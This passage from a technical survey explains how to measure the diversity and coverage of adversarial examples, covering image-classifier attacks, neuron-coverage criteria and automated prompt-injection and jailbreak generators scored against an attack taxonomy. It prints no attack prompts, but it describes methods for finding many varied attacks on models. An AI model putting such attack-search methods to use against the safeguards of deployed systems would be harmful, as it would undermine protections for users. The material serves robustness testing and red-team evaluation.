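The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares, and its exponential is an effective number of distinct examples. The score is 1 if all n examples are identical and n if no two have anything in common. Set A scores 1.92 and set B scores 2.65. Set A's score cannot exceed 2 because the set has only two distinct points.

Both measures put B above A, but they can go wrong in other cases. Mironov and Prokhorenkova take three examples in which the third has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.7 to the second. Raising the similarity between the first and second from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the set less varied, but the determinant goes up from 0.278 to 0.312. (It keeps rising until that similarity reaches 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and only then starts to fall.)

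Their counterexample for the Vendi score uses three points on a circle, compared by cosine similarity. The second is 0.6 radians from the first, and the third is 1.4 radians further on. Moving the third point another 0.1 radians away from both others should increase diversity, but the score drops from 1.941 to 1.916. The Vendi score depends on how many independent directions a set has, and two opposite points count as one direction because they lie on the same line through the centre. The move brings the third point closer to being opposite the first, so the score falls.

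Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a good diversity measure. The score should rise when the distance between any two examples increases or when something new replaces a duplicate, and it should not jump when distances change slightly. None of the 14 existing measures they examined meets all three requirements. They constructed two that do, but both are too slow to compute in practice. For now, a tester does best to report at least two measures with different weaknesses, such as mean distance and the Vendi score.

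### Four kinds of coverage

Volume coverage is the share of the failing inputs that the collection accounts for. With Γ again the set of violating inputs, and E the part of the region that the examples enclose, it is

C_vol = |E ∩ Γ| / |Γ|

The tester has to decide what area each example covers. If an example in the square covers everything within 0.25 of it along each axis, the four boxes of set B cover 100% of the square. The edges of the square cut off the boxes of set A, leaving two boxes of 0.3 by 0.3, which cover 18%. Drawing a single box around each set would reverse the ranking, giving 81% for A and 25% for B, because A's box includes the empty space between its two corners.

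The denominator |Γ| is usually unknown. With CountingProVe's interval of 2.35% to 5.22% for ACAS Xu 2.7, a tester who had enclosed failures amounting to 1% of the region would know only that the coverage was between 19% and 43%. The tester can instead estimate coverage directly by drawing random inputs, keeping those that fail, and measuring the fraction of them that lies inside E. This works only if random inputs fail often enough to give a reasonable sample.

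Volume coverage isn't much use for images. In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, even a thousand boxes, each reaching a tenth of ε in every direction from its example, would cover essentially none of the volume, however varied the examples were.

Taxonomy coverage replaces the volume with a list. If T is a list of attack techniques or types of harm,

C_tax = (number of units in T with at least one success) / |T|

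Damianakis and Psounis apply this formula to PIATLAS, their catalogue of ways to write a prompt injection, which divides 6 classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Wei and colleagues apply it to their six categories, counting a category as reached if any prompt scores above its detection threshold.

A classifier's labels provide a list that nobody has to draw up. Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, use the confusion matrix, a table with a column for each correct class and a row for each class the network might give instead. Correct answers fall on the diagonal, and each of the other cells stands for one type of mistake, such as "cat labelled as dog". Their "fault coverage" is the number of cells off the diagonal with at least one adversarial example in them. With K classes there are K(K − 1) such cells, so the share is

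C_conf = (number of off-diagonal cells reached) / (K(K − 1))

Two hours of testing on around 1,000 handwritten digits produced 10,798 adversarial examples for a small network called LeNet1, covering 56 of the 90 possible cells (62%). For a network called LeNet5, it produced 554 examples covering 16 cells (18%).

The starting images limit how many cells a search can reach. All the examples in the ball around one photograph of a cat belong in the "cat" column, so a search there can reach at most K − 1 cells. With many classes, the number of examples also limits coverage. ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has 1,000 classes and so 999,000 cells. Downing and Bultan found 1,310 adversarial examples for one ImageNet classifier, in 132 cells. Even if every example had landed in a different cell, they would have covered only 0.13% of the cells, so a raw count is more informative here. Cells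 also correspond only roughly to failure modes, since a classifier can mistake two cats for dogs for unrelated reasons.

A tester with neither a taxonomy nor class labels can count clusters. Mironov and Prokhorenkova's review includes one definition of this count, the size of the largest group of examples in which every two are more than t apart. The result depends heavily on the threshold t. Set A has two clusters at t = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, while set B has four, two and one respectively. Testers should therefore report the threshold with the count, and preferably give counts for several thresholds. The count also has no upper limit to compare against, unless the tester estimates how many clusters the search has yet to find.

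| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Variance | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Determinant | 0 | 0.19 |
| Vendi score | 1.92 | 2.65 |
| Quarters reached | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Volume coverage | 18% | 100% |
| Clusters more than 0.4 apart | 2 | 4 |
| Clusters more than 0.8 apart | 2 | 1 |

(Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates, is a different kind of measure because the inputs don't have to fail.)

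### Collections of different sizes

Downing and Bultan's adversarial examples covered 56 cells for LeNet1 and 16 for LeNet5, but they had nearly twenty times as many examples for LeNet1. Coverage never falls when examples are added, so larger collections tend to have higher coverage. It is therefore unclear from these figures alone whether LeNet1 makes a wider variety of mistakes or just more of them.

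To find out, a tester can cut the collections to the same size. If n is the size of the full collection and m_u is the number of examples in it that belong to unit u, a random sample of k examples reaches on average

Σ_u [ 1 − C(n − m_u, k) / C(n, k) ]

units, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each term is the probability that the sample includes at least one example of u. For samples of two from the square, set A reaches 1.67 quarters on average and set B reaches 2.

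Damianakis and Psounis compared attackers at an equal number of successes by drawing 5,000 random samples of 98 successes for each attacker and averaging the number of techniques in them. The full collections from AUTOPI and PIMiner contained 31 and 22 techniques. At 98 successes each, the averages were 22.9 and 20.4, which reduced the gap from nine techniques to 2.5.

Equal-sized samples mostly miss rare techniques. A technique that occurs once in 400 successes has about a one-in-four chance of appearing in a sample of 98, but a defender may care a great deal about a rare technique that works. It makes sense to report one figure for equal-sized samples, to compare attackers, and another for the full set, to show what the search found.

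The Vendi score also grows with the number of examples, so it needs the same treatment. Mean pairwise distance does not, but it is unreliable with few examples and undefined with only one. In Wang and colleagues' study, Rainbow Teaming apparently succeeded only once against GPT-5.2. Its success rate was 0.5%, and all the success rates in the study are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200 requests. Wang and colleagues report a diversity below 0.001 for this case and conclude that Rainbow Teaming produces virtually identical prompts, but with a single success there is no pair to compare.

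### Who draws the list and who applies it

AUTOPI's successful attacks covered all six PIATLAS classes, 31 of the 34 techniques and 78 of the 132 sub-techniques. Coverage is therefore 100%, 91% or 59%, depending on the level. Adding a newly discovered technique to the catalogue would lower technique coverage even if the attacks stayed the same, and merging two similar techniques could raise it.

The scoring also risks being circular, because Damianakis and Psounis wrote the taxonomy, built an attacker that works through it entry by entry, and scored that attacker by the same taxonomy. To reduce this risk, they showed the labellers only the text of each injection, not which attacker had written it or which technique it was supposed to use. Of the injections from AUTOPI's sweep through the taxonomy, 73% received the sub-technique label that the attacker had aimed for. As a further check, they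 measured embedding distances, which don't depend on the taxonomy. These precautions deal with biased labelling, but a rival attacker that used a technique missing from PIATLAS would still get no credit for it.

Three separate calls to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels, and a label counted if at least two calls gave it. Their sets of labels overlapped by 84% on average for sub-techniques and 96% for classes. Three calls to one model can make the same mistake, so this agreement doesn't show that the labels were accurate. Judged against reference labels that one of the authors had helped to settle, a single call found 87% of the sub-techniques present, and 89% of those it named were correct. One success is enough to cover a unit, so a few wrong labels on rare sub-techniques could noticeably change the coverage score.

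An example can also belong to several units at once. In one test, Damianakis and Psounis compared samples of eight successes. PIMiner's reached 16.9 techniques and AUTOPI's only 8.8, largely because a PIMiner injection combined about five techniques and an AUTOPI injection fewer than two. To see how much the injections differed from each other, they also used the Jaccard distance between two sets of labels P and Q:

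J(P, Q) = 1 − |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|

The Jaccard distance between two injections is 0 if they use exactly the same techniques and 1 if they share none. The average was 0.75 for PIMiner and 0.90 for AUTOPI, although PIMiner had higher coverage. PIMiner packed more techniques into each injection but reused many of them across injections. Unlike coverage, the Jaccard distance is biased toward injections with fewer techniques, because short lists of labels are less likely to overlap.

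### False successes

An example wrongly counted as adversarial can distort a coverage score more than a success rate. One such example among a thousand changes the success rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but if it is the only example in its category, it adds a whole category to the coverage.

Suppose a program checks a model's replies to 1,000 prompts for each of six harms and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. For a harm the model never produces, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. Without further checks, the model would almost certainly appear to fail in all six categories. Wei and colleagues therefore had experts validate the vulnerabilities, and they report the false-positive rate separately from coverage.

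Lenient judges are especially risky for varied collections. Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation attack in which most of the replies without a stock refusal were harmless. Someone who counted all of those replies as successes, and every language as a failure mode, could report nearly complete coverage.

If two photographs with different correct labels are close together, the balls around them can overlap, and an image in the overlap has no clear correct label. Downing and Bultan discard any apparent failure in such an overlap. In one test of LeNet5 with a large radius, this removed 342 of 12,098 failures. That is under 3%, but the effect on coverage could be larger if those failures were the only ones in their cells.

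A prompt that worked once on a language model may, by chance, not work again. Wei and colleagues rerun successful prompts and report how many succeed in repeated trials. A tester could also count a category as covered only if at least one of its prompts succeeds in, say, three of five attempts. Stricter rules miss some real failures but are worth using when successes are scarce. For a target on which each attacker had only four to six successes, Damianakis and Psounis counted a label only if all three labellers gave it.

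### Variance within a collection and between runs

"Variance" can also mean how much a score changes when the tester repeats the whole search. Most searches begin from random points or use language models that choose words at random, so two runs of the same tool can return different collections. If R runs give scores Y_1, …, Y_R with average Ȳ, the variance between runs is

s² = Σ (Y_r − Ȳ)² / (R − 1)

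Here Y can be any measure, including coverage or the mean pairwise distance. The variance between runs has no fixed relation to the spread of the examples. For example, if a tool returns set A on every run, the examples have a large spread but the variance is zero.

A report needs to include the spread of the examples, which describes the collection, and the variance between runs, which shows whether another run would have given a similar result. Suppose one tool returns set A half the time and set B the other half, while a rival always reaches three quarters of the square. Both reach three quarters on average, but a tester who runs each tool once will find the first one clearly worse or clearly better, depending on which set it returns.

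Even together, the two figures can fail to show how much several runs cover between them. A third tool might pick a quarter at random on each run and return four nearly identical examples from it. Its spread is close to zero, and its coverage is one quarter every time, so the variance of its coverage is also zero. But different runs can land in different quarters, and four runs combined cover 2.7 quarters on average. If a tester has several runs, their combined coverage is also worth reporting.

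Papers also report standard deviations across models instead of repeated runs. Deng and colleagues tested ways of writing attack prompts on six language models and reported how much each method's diversity score varied between models. Prompts written in the character of a political strategist had an average diversity of 0.553, compared with 0.592 for a baseline without characters. For methods with a fixed expert character, the standard deviation across models was about 0.08, twice the difference between those averages. This spread is a reason for caution about the ranking, but it combines real differences between models with chance variation. Repeating the search on the same model would separate the two.

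Pairwise distances within one collection can't replace repeated runs either. A set of 98 examples has 4,753 pairs, but each example appears in 97 of them, so one unusual example affects 97 distances. A tester who treated the distances as independent measurements would get an error bar that is far too small.

### Making a figure comparable

Someone who wants to compare a coverage or spread figure with another needs to know at least the following:

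- the region, including the starting inputs, the permitted changes and the attacker's budget
- what counts as a success, who or what judged it, and how often a success works again
- how many successes went into the figure, whether they include several from the same starting input, and the sample size used for comparison
- for spread, the distance or encoder, and whether the tester removed duplicates and masked the goals
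- for coverage, the full list of units, its version, the rule for assigning examples to them, and the number reached as well as the percentage
- the number of complete runs and how much the figure varied between them.

Papers should report the stopping rule along with the budget. By default, AUTOPI stops at the first success in each scenario, so the order in which it tries techniques affects which ones are credited with successes. A technique near the end of the list may have no successes either because it doesn't work or because earlier techniques had already succeeded in every scenario where it would have worked.

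The comparison by Damianakis and Psounis meets most of these conditions. It gives the sample size, the taxonomy, the voting rule and the encoders. Its 5,000 random samples show how coverage depends on which successes are sampled, but they come from one run of each attacker's search, so they can't show how much a second run would differ. Damianakis and Psounis also released AUTOPI's generated attacks, so anyone who prefers a different taxonomy or distance can recompute AUTOPI's scores.

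## Does neuron coverage show how thorough a robustness test is?

Neuron coverage measures how much of the network a set of inputs activates, whereas the coverage measures in the last section depend on where adversarial examples lie or which techniques they use. The idea comes from software testing, where code coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Tests can't expose a bug in a line they never run, so developers can use low coverage to find where to add tests. Full coverage doesn't prove a program correct, because a line can work on one input and fail on another.

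In 2017 Pei and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in a tool called DeepXplore, which measures coverage of neurons instead of statements. DeepXplore alters images to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive, and keeps an altered image if at least one of several similarly trained networks misclassifies it. According to *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers* (Piat, Fadili and Jurie, 2023), the reasoning was that adversarial examples exploit parts of a network that training left unused.

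### Counting active neurons

Let N be the set of neurons, T a set of test inputs, and out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, scaled to run from 0 to 1 within its layer. For an activation threshold t, neuron coverage is

NC(T, t) = |{ n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T }| / |N|

Suppose a network has four neurons, and two images produce these outputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
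|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Second image | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first image activates neuron 1 and the second activates neurons 2 and 4, so coverage is 75%. With 0.85, coverage is 25%. With 0.05, the first image alone gives 75% coverage and the second adds nothing.

The threshold matters just as much in real networks. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the neuron coverage of unaltered test images on eight networks. Average coverage was 85.6% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

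Neuron coverage differs from code coverage in other ways too. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that an "inactive" neuron can still affect the network's answer, whereas a statement that doesn't run has no effect. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) note in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that software testers expect inputs that run the same code to pass or fail together. Adversarial examples break that assumption, since an image and its barely altered copy can get different answers.

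### Finer criteria

Later criteria record more than whether a neuron was active. In 2018 Ma and colleagues introduced several of them under the name DeepGauge. For k-multisection coverage, the tester first runs the training data to find the range of each neuron's output and divides that range into k equal sections. The score is

KMNC = (number of sections that at least one input reaches) / (k · |N|)

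If a neuron's training range is 0 to 10 and k is 5, outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of its five sections, or 40%. An output of 12 reaches none of them, but it counts towards neuron boundary coverage, a companion measure for outputs outside the training range.

Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, considers many neurons together. It measures how far the pattern of neuron outputs for a new input is from the patterns for the training data. To turn this into a coverage score, the tester divides the range of surprise values into intervals and counts how many the test set reaches.

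The layer-wise criterion NLC, from Yuan and colleagues, does without thresholds and sections. It measures how much the neurons' outputs vary across the test set and how far neurons in the same layer vary together:

NLC = Σ_l (1 / m_l²) · Σ_i Σ_j |cov(n_i, n_j)|

Here m_l is the number of neurons in layer l, and cov(n_i, n_j) is the covariance of the outputs of neurons n_i and n_j. When i = j, this is the variance of that neuron's output.

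### Coverage and the number of failures

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage helps find failures. They took PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error, and added a term to each that favors images that spread activity more evenly across a layer. By varying the weight of this term, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for digit classifiers, CIFAR-10 classifiers and networks that steer cars. They correlated coverage with attack success rate for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds.

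Of these 64 correlations, 2 were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. As the weight of the new term rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Naturalness correlated negatively with coverage in 44 of 64 cases, and higher coverage was associated with predictions that favoured certain classes in 21.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising neuron coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test suite. However, any attack that pursues a second goal is likely to do worse at its first, and the correlations between coverage and attack success were erratic and mostly weak. For one digit classifier, coverage at a threshold of 0.2 had a correlation of 0.76 with the success of the Carlini–Wagner attack and −0.16 with that of PGD. There is therefore better evidence that neuron coverage doesn't predict the number of failures than that raising it reduces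 that number.

Piat and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their own coverage measure. PGD cut an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 82% to 13%, but when they added a heavily weighted coverage term, accuracy fell only to 79%. An attack optimized only for coverage left accuracy at 81%, slightly above the 80% under random noise.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. They trained 25 networks and retrained each on adversarial examples, once for each of three attacks, which gave 100 networks. Their toolkit, DRTest, computed 25 metrics for these networks. One was the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an image has to change before the network can get it wrong. Neuron coverage had a rank correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with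 this score, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust.

This is weaker evidence about tests than it may seem, because Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network trained on a given dataset. They were therefore comparing networks, and a thorough test can show that a network is either fragile or robust. In a more relevant comparison, they added the adversarial examples to the test set and found that larger gains in coverage were not associated with larger gains in robustness after retraining.

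*RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues) replaced coverage with a measure based on the loss. This measure uses the gradient to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the ball, and the search collects examples for which the estimate is very low or very high. In the same time, the coverage-guided tool ADAPT generated more adversarial examples than RobOT, 10,457 on average against 7,897. But networks retrained on RobOT's examples classified 39.67% of a set of attacked images correctly, compared with 24.79% for those retrained on ADAPT's. The attacked images came from PGD and a one-step relative of it, which also work by increasing the loss, so the comparison may favour RobOT.

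*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, also reports a weak correlation between coverage and robustness.

### Coverage and distinct faults

A hundred successful attacks may all expose the same weakness, and the attack success rate would not show it. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore tried to count distinct faults. They took the natural images that a network had misclassified, described each by its visual features, its correct label and the label the network gave it, then grouped similar images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault.

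To check the clusters, they took the ten largest for each of two networks and, for each cluster, retrained the network on its original training data plus 85% of the cluster's images. On average, the two retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the images held back from the same cluster, but only 28% and 30% of those in other clusters. So the images in a cluster seemed to share a cause, although the clusters didn't separate the causes perfectly.

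They then drew 60 random sets of test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, and counted the faults in each set. On four of the networks they tested, geometric diversity, the determinant-based measure of spread, had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.39 with the number of faults. Neuron coverage had a statistically significant correlation in only 2 of the 20 combinations of network and set size.

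The same visual features went into both the clusters and the diversity score, so varied sets might simply reach more clusters of any kind, in which case the correlation would not be evidence about faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked this on two networks by clustering the whole test set, including correctly classified images. Sets that reached more of these general clusters did not contain more faults. But a correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the variation between sets unexplained, and the result may not carry over to adversarial examples that all start from one photograph and look nearly identical.

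### The dispute over NLC

Yuan and colleagues agree that the older criteria work badly, but they blame the design of those criteria. In one test, they compared the 10,000 real test images of CIFAR-10 with 100,000 noisy copies of just 100 of them. On a ResNet50 image network, the real images added 8.5 percentage points to the k-multisection coverage of the training data, while the copies added 28.4. NLC was higher for the real images, at 1.03, than for the copies, at 0.47.

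They also used each criterion to guide a search that repeatedly alters images and keeps a change if it is small enough and raises the score. On ImageNet, the search guided by NLC produced 9,975 misclassified images across 732 classes, while random alteration produced 6,448 across 595 classes. The search guided by neuron coverage produced only 3,309 misclassified images, but these spanned 672 classes, more than random alteration reached.

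This is the best evidence that internal coverage can help a search find varied failures, but the random search had no limit on the size of its changes. One of the older criteria, which counts patterns of the most active neurons, is a fairer baseline. Nearly every ImageNet picture has a new pattern, so a search using this criterion accepts almost any change that is small enough. That search reached 711 classes, which suggests that much of the extra variety came from the size limit.

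Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC doesn't qualify as a coverage criterion. (Two of them had helped devise surprise adequacy, a rival to NLC.) A new test can't undo what earlier tests covered, so a coverage score should never fall as a test set grows, but NLC can. For example, if two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

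Yuan and colleagues anticipated this and update the score only when it would rise, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The same four inputs score 100 if the extreme ones come first and 62.5 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

Because NLC adds up covariances, it can also fall when a test covers more combinations of neuron outputs. With two neurons, inputs that produce the outputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have an NLC of 1. Adding inputs that produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1) completes the four combinations but halves the score to 0.5, because the two outputs are no longer correlated. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which rises from 0 to 1 in this example. They accept that this would not solve NLC's other problems. For example, the last layer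 supplied more than 89% of the total in every case they measured, so the score barely reflects the rest of the network.

Kim and colleagues also object that Yuan and colleagues judged the criteria by assuming that a set of adversarial examples should score higher than ordinary test images because it exposes more failures. They argue that coverage and fault-finding are different goals. A set made up entirely of corner cases can find many faults while leaving most of the network's normal behaviour untested, so a sound coverage measure might well give it a low score.

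This argument is convincing, but it also weakens the case against the older criteria, because Harel-Canada and colleagues judged neuron coverage partly by the number of failures. Kim and colleagues also do not separate the two goals completely. They write that a coverage criterion is ultimately meant to ensure that a test set can detect most faults, and they recommend comparing criteria on test sets that reveal different numbers of real or artificial faults.

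Kim and colleagues' own experiment with artificial faults is less convincing. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer make a poor test set. Kim and colleagues created 101 faulty versions of a network and found that such images exposed 46 of them, while the ordinary test images exposed 44. The difference is small, and Kim and colleagues appear to have altered the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues altered only a tenth of theirs.

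Yuan and colleagues answered some of these points in their original paper. They write that neural network coverage is not simply analogous to code coverage, because neurons have continuous outputs and work together. They therefore set no maximum for NLC and advise developers to raise it as high as they can. They take a score that has stopped rising as a sign that the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour.

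The two sides disagree less about using NLC to guide a search. Kim and colleagues agree that it could be useful there and describe the search experiments as properly designed. But a score that has stopped rising is a poor reason to stop testing. In the two-neuron example, if (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are tested first, the score stays at 1 even though half of the combinations are untried.

### Coverage of a set of adversarial examples

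A tester can use internal coverage to check whether a collection of adversarial examples pushes the network into states that ordinary inputs don't produce. The tester has to measure the unaltered images first, because they may already activate most of the neurons. But an unusual state is not necessarily a failure. In one of Yuan and colleagues' experiments on ResNet50, Carlini–Wagner examples that fooled the network raised neuron boundary coverage by 3.9 percentage points. A set of 1,000 images that had the same kind of change but did not fool the network raised it by 3.3 points.

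High coverage also doesn't mean that few failures remain. Test images can activate every neuron without causing an error, and a failure may depend on a combination of neuron outputs that the coverage score doesn't measure. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises the possibility that a test set has high coverage because it shares the training set's biases. For example, if every cow in both sets stands on grass, the test images may activate all the neurons that respond to cows and grass without testing how the network handles a cow on a beach.

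Low coverage also doesn't show that a collection is narrow, because inputs that cause failures for different reasons can activate the same neurons. A tester can still use coverage to guide a search, but should count the distinct failures separately. To see whether coverage helped, the tester should also run the same search without the coverage term, keeping the same limits on changes to the inputs.

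## How can a search return many different adversarial examples?

The simplest way to collect many adversarial examples is to run an ordinary attack many times from different starting points. For more variety, a tester can penalise similarity between examples or train a second network to generate varied ones. Some methods can return a whole region of failing inputs instead of separate points, but so far only for fairly small networks.

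### Restarting from random points

PGD increases the loss from its starting point, so different starting points can lead to different local maxima. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much these maxima differ. They took images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

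The peaks were far apart, with a straight-line distance between two of them close to that between two random points in the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is about ε · √(2 · 3072 / 3), or 45ε, compared with 111ε between opposite corners of the ball. The loss dipped along the line between the peaks, which shows that they were separate. For each image, the peaks were nearly equal in height, with final losses in a narrow range and no outliers, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on adversarial examples.

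If the peaks of the loss around an image are equally high, extra restarts are more likely to add adversarial examples to the collection than to change whether the search finds any. The loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. With ten classes, the classifier is certainly wrong if q is below 0.1 (a loss above 2.3) and certainly right if q is above 0.5 (a loss below 0.69). If every restart ends with a loss between 5 and 6, they all produce adversarial examples, so the first is enough to show that the image has one. If every restart ends near 0.2, none of them produces one. A later restart can change the result only if the peaks for that image are close to the threshold for misclassification.

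Some later measurements fit this account. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had 57.2% accuracy under a 100-step attack without restarts. With 1,000 restarts, accuracy was 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 test images. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two designs for one component of an image network. Running PGD from three random starts raised the attack success rate for both designs but did not change which was more vulnerable.

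Restarts matter much more when a defence has distorted the loss surface. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied several defences that constrain a network's raw outputs, or "logits", during training. The table shows some of their robust accuracy results on 1,000 MNIST images, with 200 steps per PGD run.

| Defence | 1 start | 10,000 starts |
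|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The first two defences left the loss surface full of low peaks, and for some images only a few starting points led to a peak high enough to fool the classifier. If one start in 1,000 leads to such a peak, a single run will almost certainly miss it, while 10,000 runs will find one with a probability above 99.99%. Those runs take two million gradient steps for one image. The extra starts also reverse the order of the last two rows. Adding logit pairing to adversarial training seems to help slightly when measured with one start, but seems to do harm when measured with 10,000.

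Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out isolated peaks in the loss much higher than the rest. If the final losses of the first few dozen restarts vary widely, a tester has some warning that more restarts may change the verdict. But if only one start in 1,000 succeeds, those first few dozen will probably not include it.

Changing how an attack chooses its steps can work better than adding random starts. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) describes ACG, an attack that combines each new gradient with earlier search directions. Five 100-step runs from random starts had almost the same success rate as one 500-step run from a fixed start, so the random starts contributed very little. ACG also did better than a refined version of PGD, whose steps tended to lead back to the same peak in the loss.

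Restarts have a more basic problem as a way of collecting varied examples. The peaks that Mądry and colleagues found were about as far apart as their random starting points, so part of the distance may be noise left over from those points. Two examples can differ in every pixel and still exploit the same weakness in the model. Some attacks also end up in nearly the same place wherever they begin.

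### Penalising similar examples

The One-Pixel Attack, which Su and colleagues published in 2019, searches for a change to one pixel's colour that makes the classifier fail. Each candidate consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion candidates.

The attack searches them by differential evolution. It starts with a population of random candidates and makes new ones by the rule

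v = z₁ + W · (z₂ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are random members of the population and W is usually 0.5. A new candidate replaces its parent if it has a higher fitness, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. As the population gathers around the best pixel, the differences between its members shrink. The steps then shrink too, and the search ends with a set of near copies.

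Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, prevent this with fitness sharing, a technique from the 1980s that makes crowded candidates less fit. Their attack, VrdAttack, replaces the fitness F_i of candidate i with

F′_i = F_i / Σ_j sh(d_ij)

where sh(d) = 1 − (d/γ)^α if d is less than γ, and 0 otherwise. Here d_ij is the distance between the pixels that candidates i and j change, γ is the "sharing radius", and α sets how quickly the penalty fades with distance. The sum includes the candidate itself, at distance 0, which contributes 1. A candidate with no neighbours inside the radius therefore keeps its full fitness.

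Zhao and colleagues use a radius of 4 pixels and α = 1 for CIFAR-10. Suppose two candidates, each with a fitness of 0.9, change neighbouring pixels at a distance of 1. Each adds 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 to the other's sum, so both drop to 0.9 / 1.75 ≈ 0.51. A candidate with a fitness of 0.6 and no neighbours then ranks above them. If the pair were 2 pixels apart, they would drop to 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6 and tie with it. Ten candidates on the same pixel, each with a fitness of 0.9, would drop to 0.09.

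VrdAttack also changes which candidates survive. It pools new candidates with their parents and discards the half with the lowest shared fitness. This could remove both members of a strong pair at once, so the attack always keeps the candidate with the highest original fitness.

Zhao and colleagues compared VrdAttack with ten combined runs of the One-Pixel Attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They also tried a nearly brute-force method that runs a short search on each pixel. The table gives the results for the ResNet18 network. A pixel is "vulnerable" if changing it alone can make the classifier fail.

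| | VrdAttack | One-Pixel Attack, 10 runs | Pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images broken | 28.4% | 27.2% | 28.5% |
| Vulnerable pixels per broken image | 37.3 | 1.3 | 23.3 |
| Mean distance between successes | 5.81 | 0.27 | 4.63 |
| Seconds per image | 4.6 | 42.1 | 8.4 |

All three methods found adversarial examples for nearly the same share of images, so a tester who only wanted to know whether an image had one would have gained almost nothing from VrdAttack. But VrdAttack found 29 times as many vulnerable pixels as the One-Pixel Attack in about a ninth of the time.

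That ratio exaggerates the benefit of fitness sharing, because Su and colleagues designed the One-Pixel Attack to find one pixel that works rather than a varied set. Its broken images had an average of 1.3 vulnerable pixels, so at least 70% of them had only one. An image with one vulnerable pixel has no distance to measure, so the mean of 0.27 must include many zeros.

The pixel-by-pixel search is a fairer comparison. It tried 40 colours on each of the 1,024 pixels, for a total of 40,960 queries, about twice as many as VrdAttack needs with a population of 200 and 100 rounds. VrdAttack still found 1.6 times as many pixels. But Zhao and colleagues chose the radius of 4 because, among values from 1 to 8, it gave the highest pixel count on ResNet18, the same network as in the table. VrdAttack's advantage would probably be somewhat smaller on a new network.

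None of these counts is the true number of vulnerable pixels. The pixel-by-pixel search tries only 40 of 16.8 million colours, so it can easily miss a vulnerable pixel. VrdAttack can't return more than 200 pixels, its population size, and its penalty makes it less likely to return the neighbours of a pixel it has already found.

### What the size of a collection adds

Classifiers can also rank differently by the number of adversarial examples found per image than by the number of images successfully attacked. Zhao and colleagues ran targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, on ResNet18, Network in Network and VGG16. They tried to make each network misclassify each of 500 images as each of the nine wrong classes.

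| | ResNet18 | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success rate | 5.0% | 5.6% | 13.2% |
| Vulnerable pixels per success | 29.4 | 27.9 | 20.6 |
| Vulnerable pixels per attempt | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

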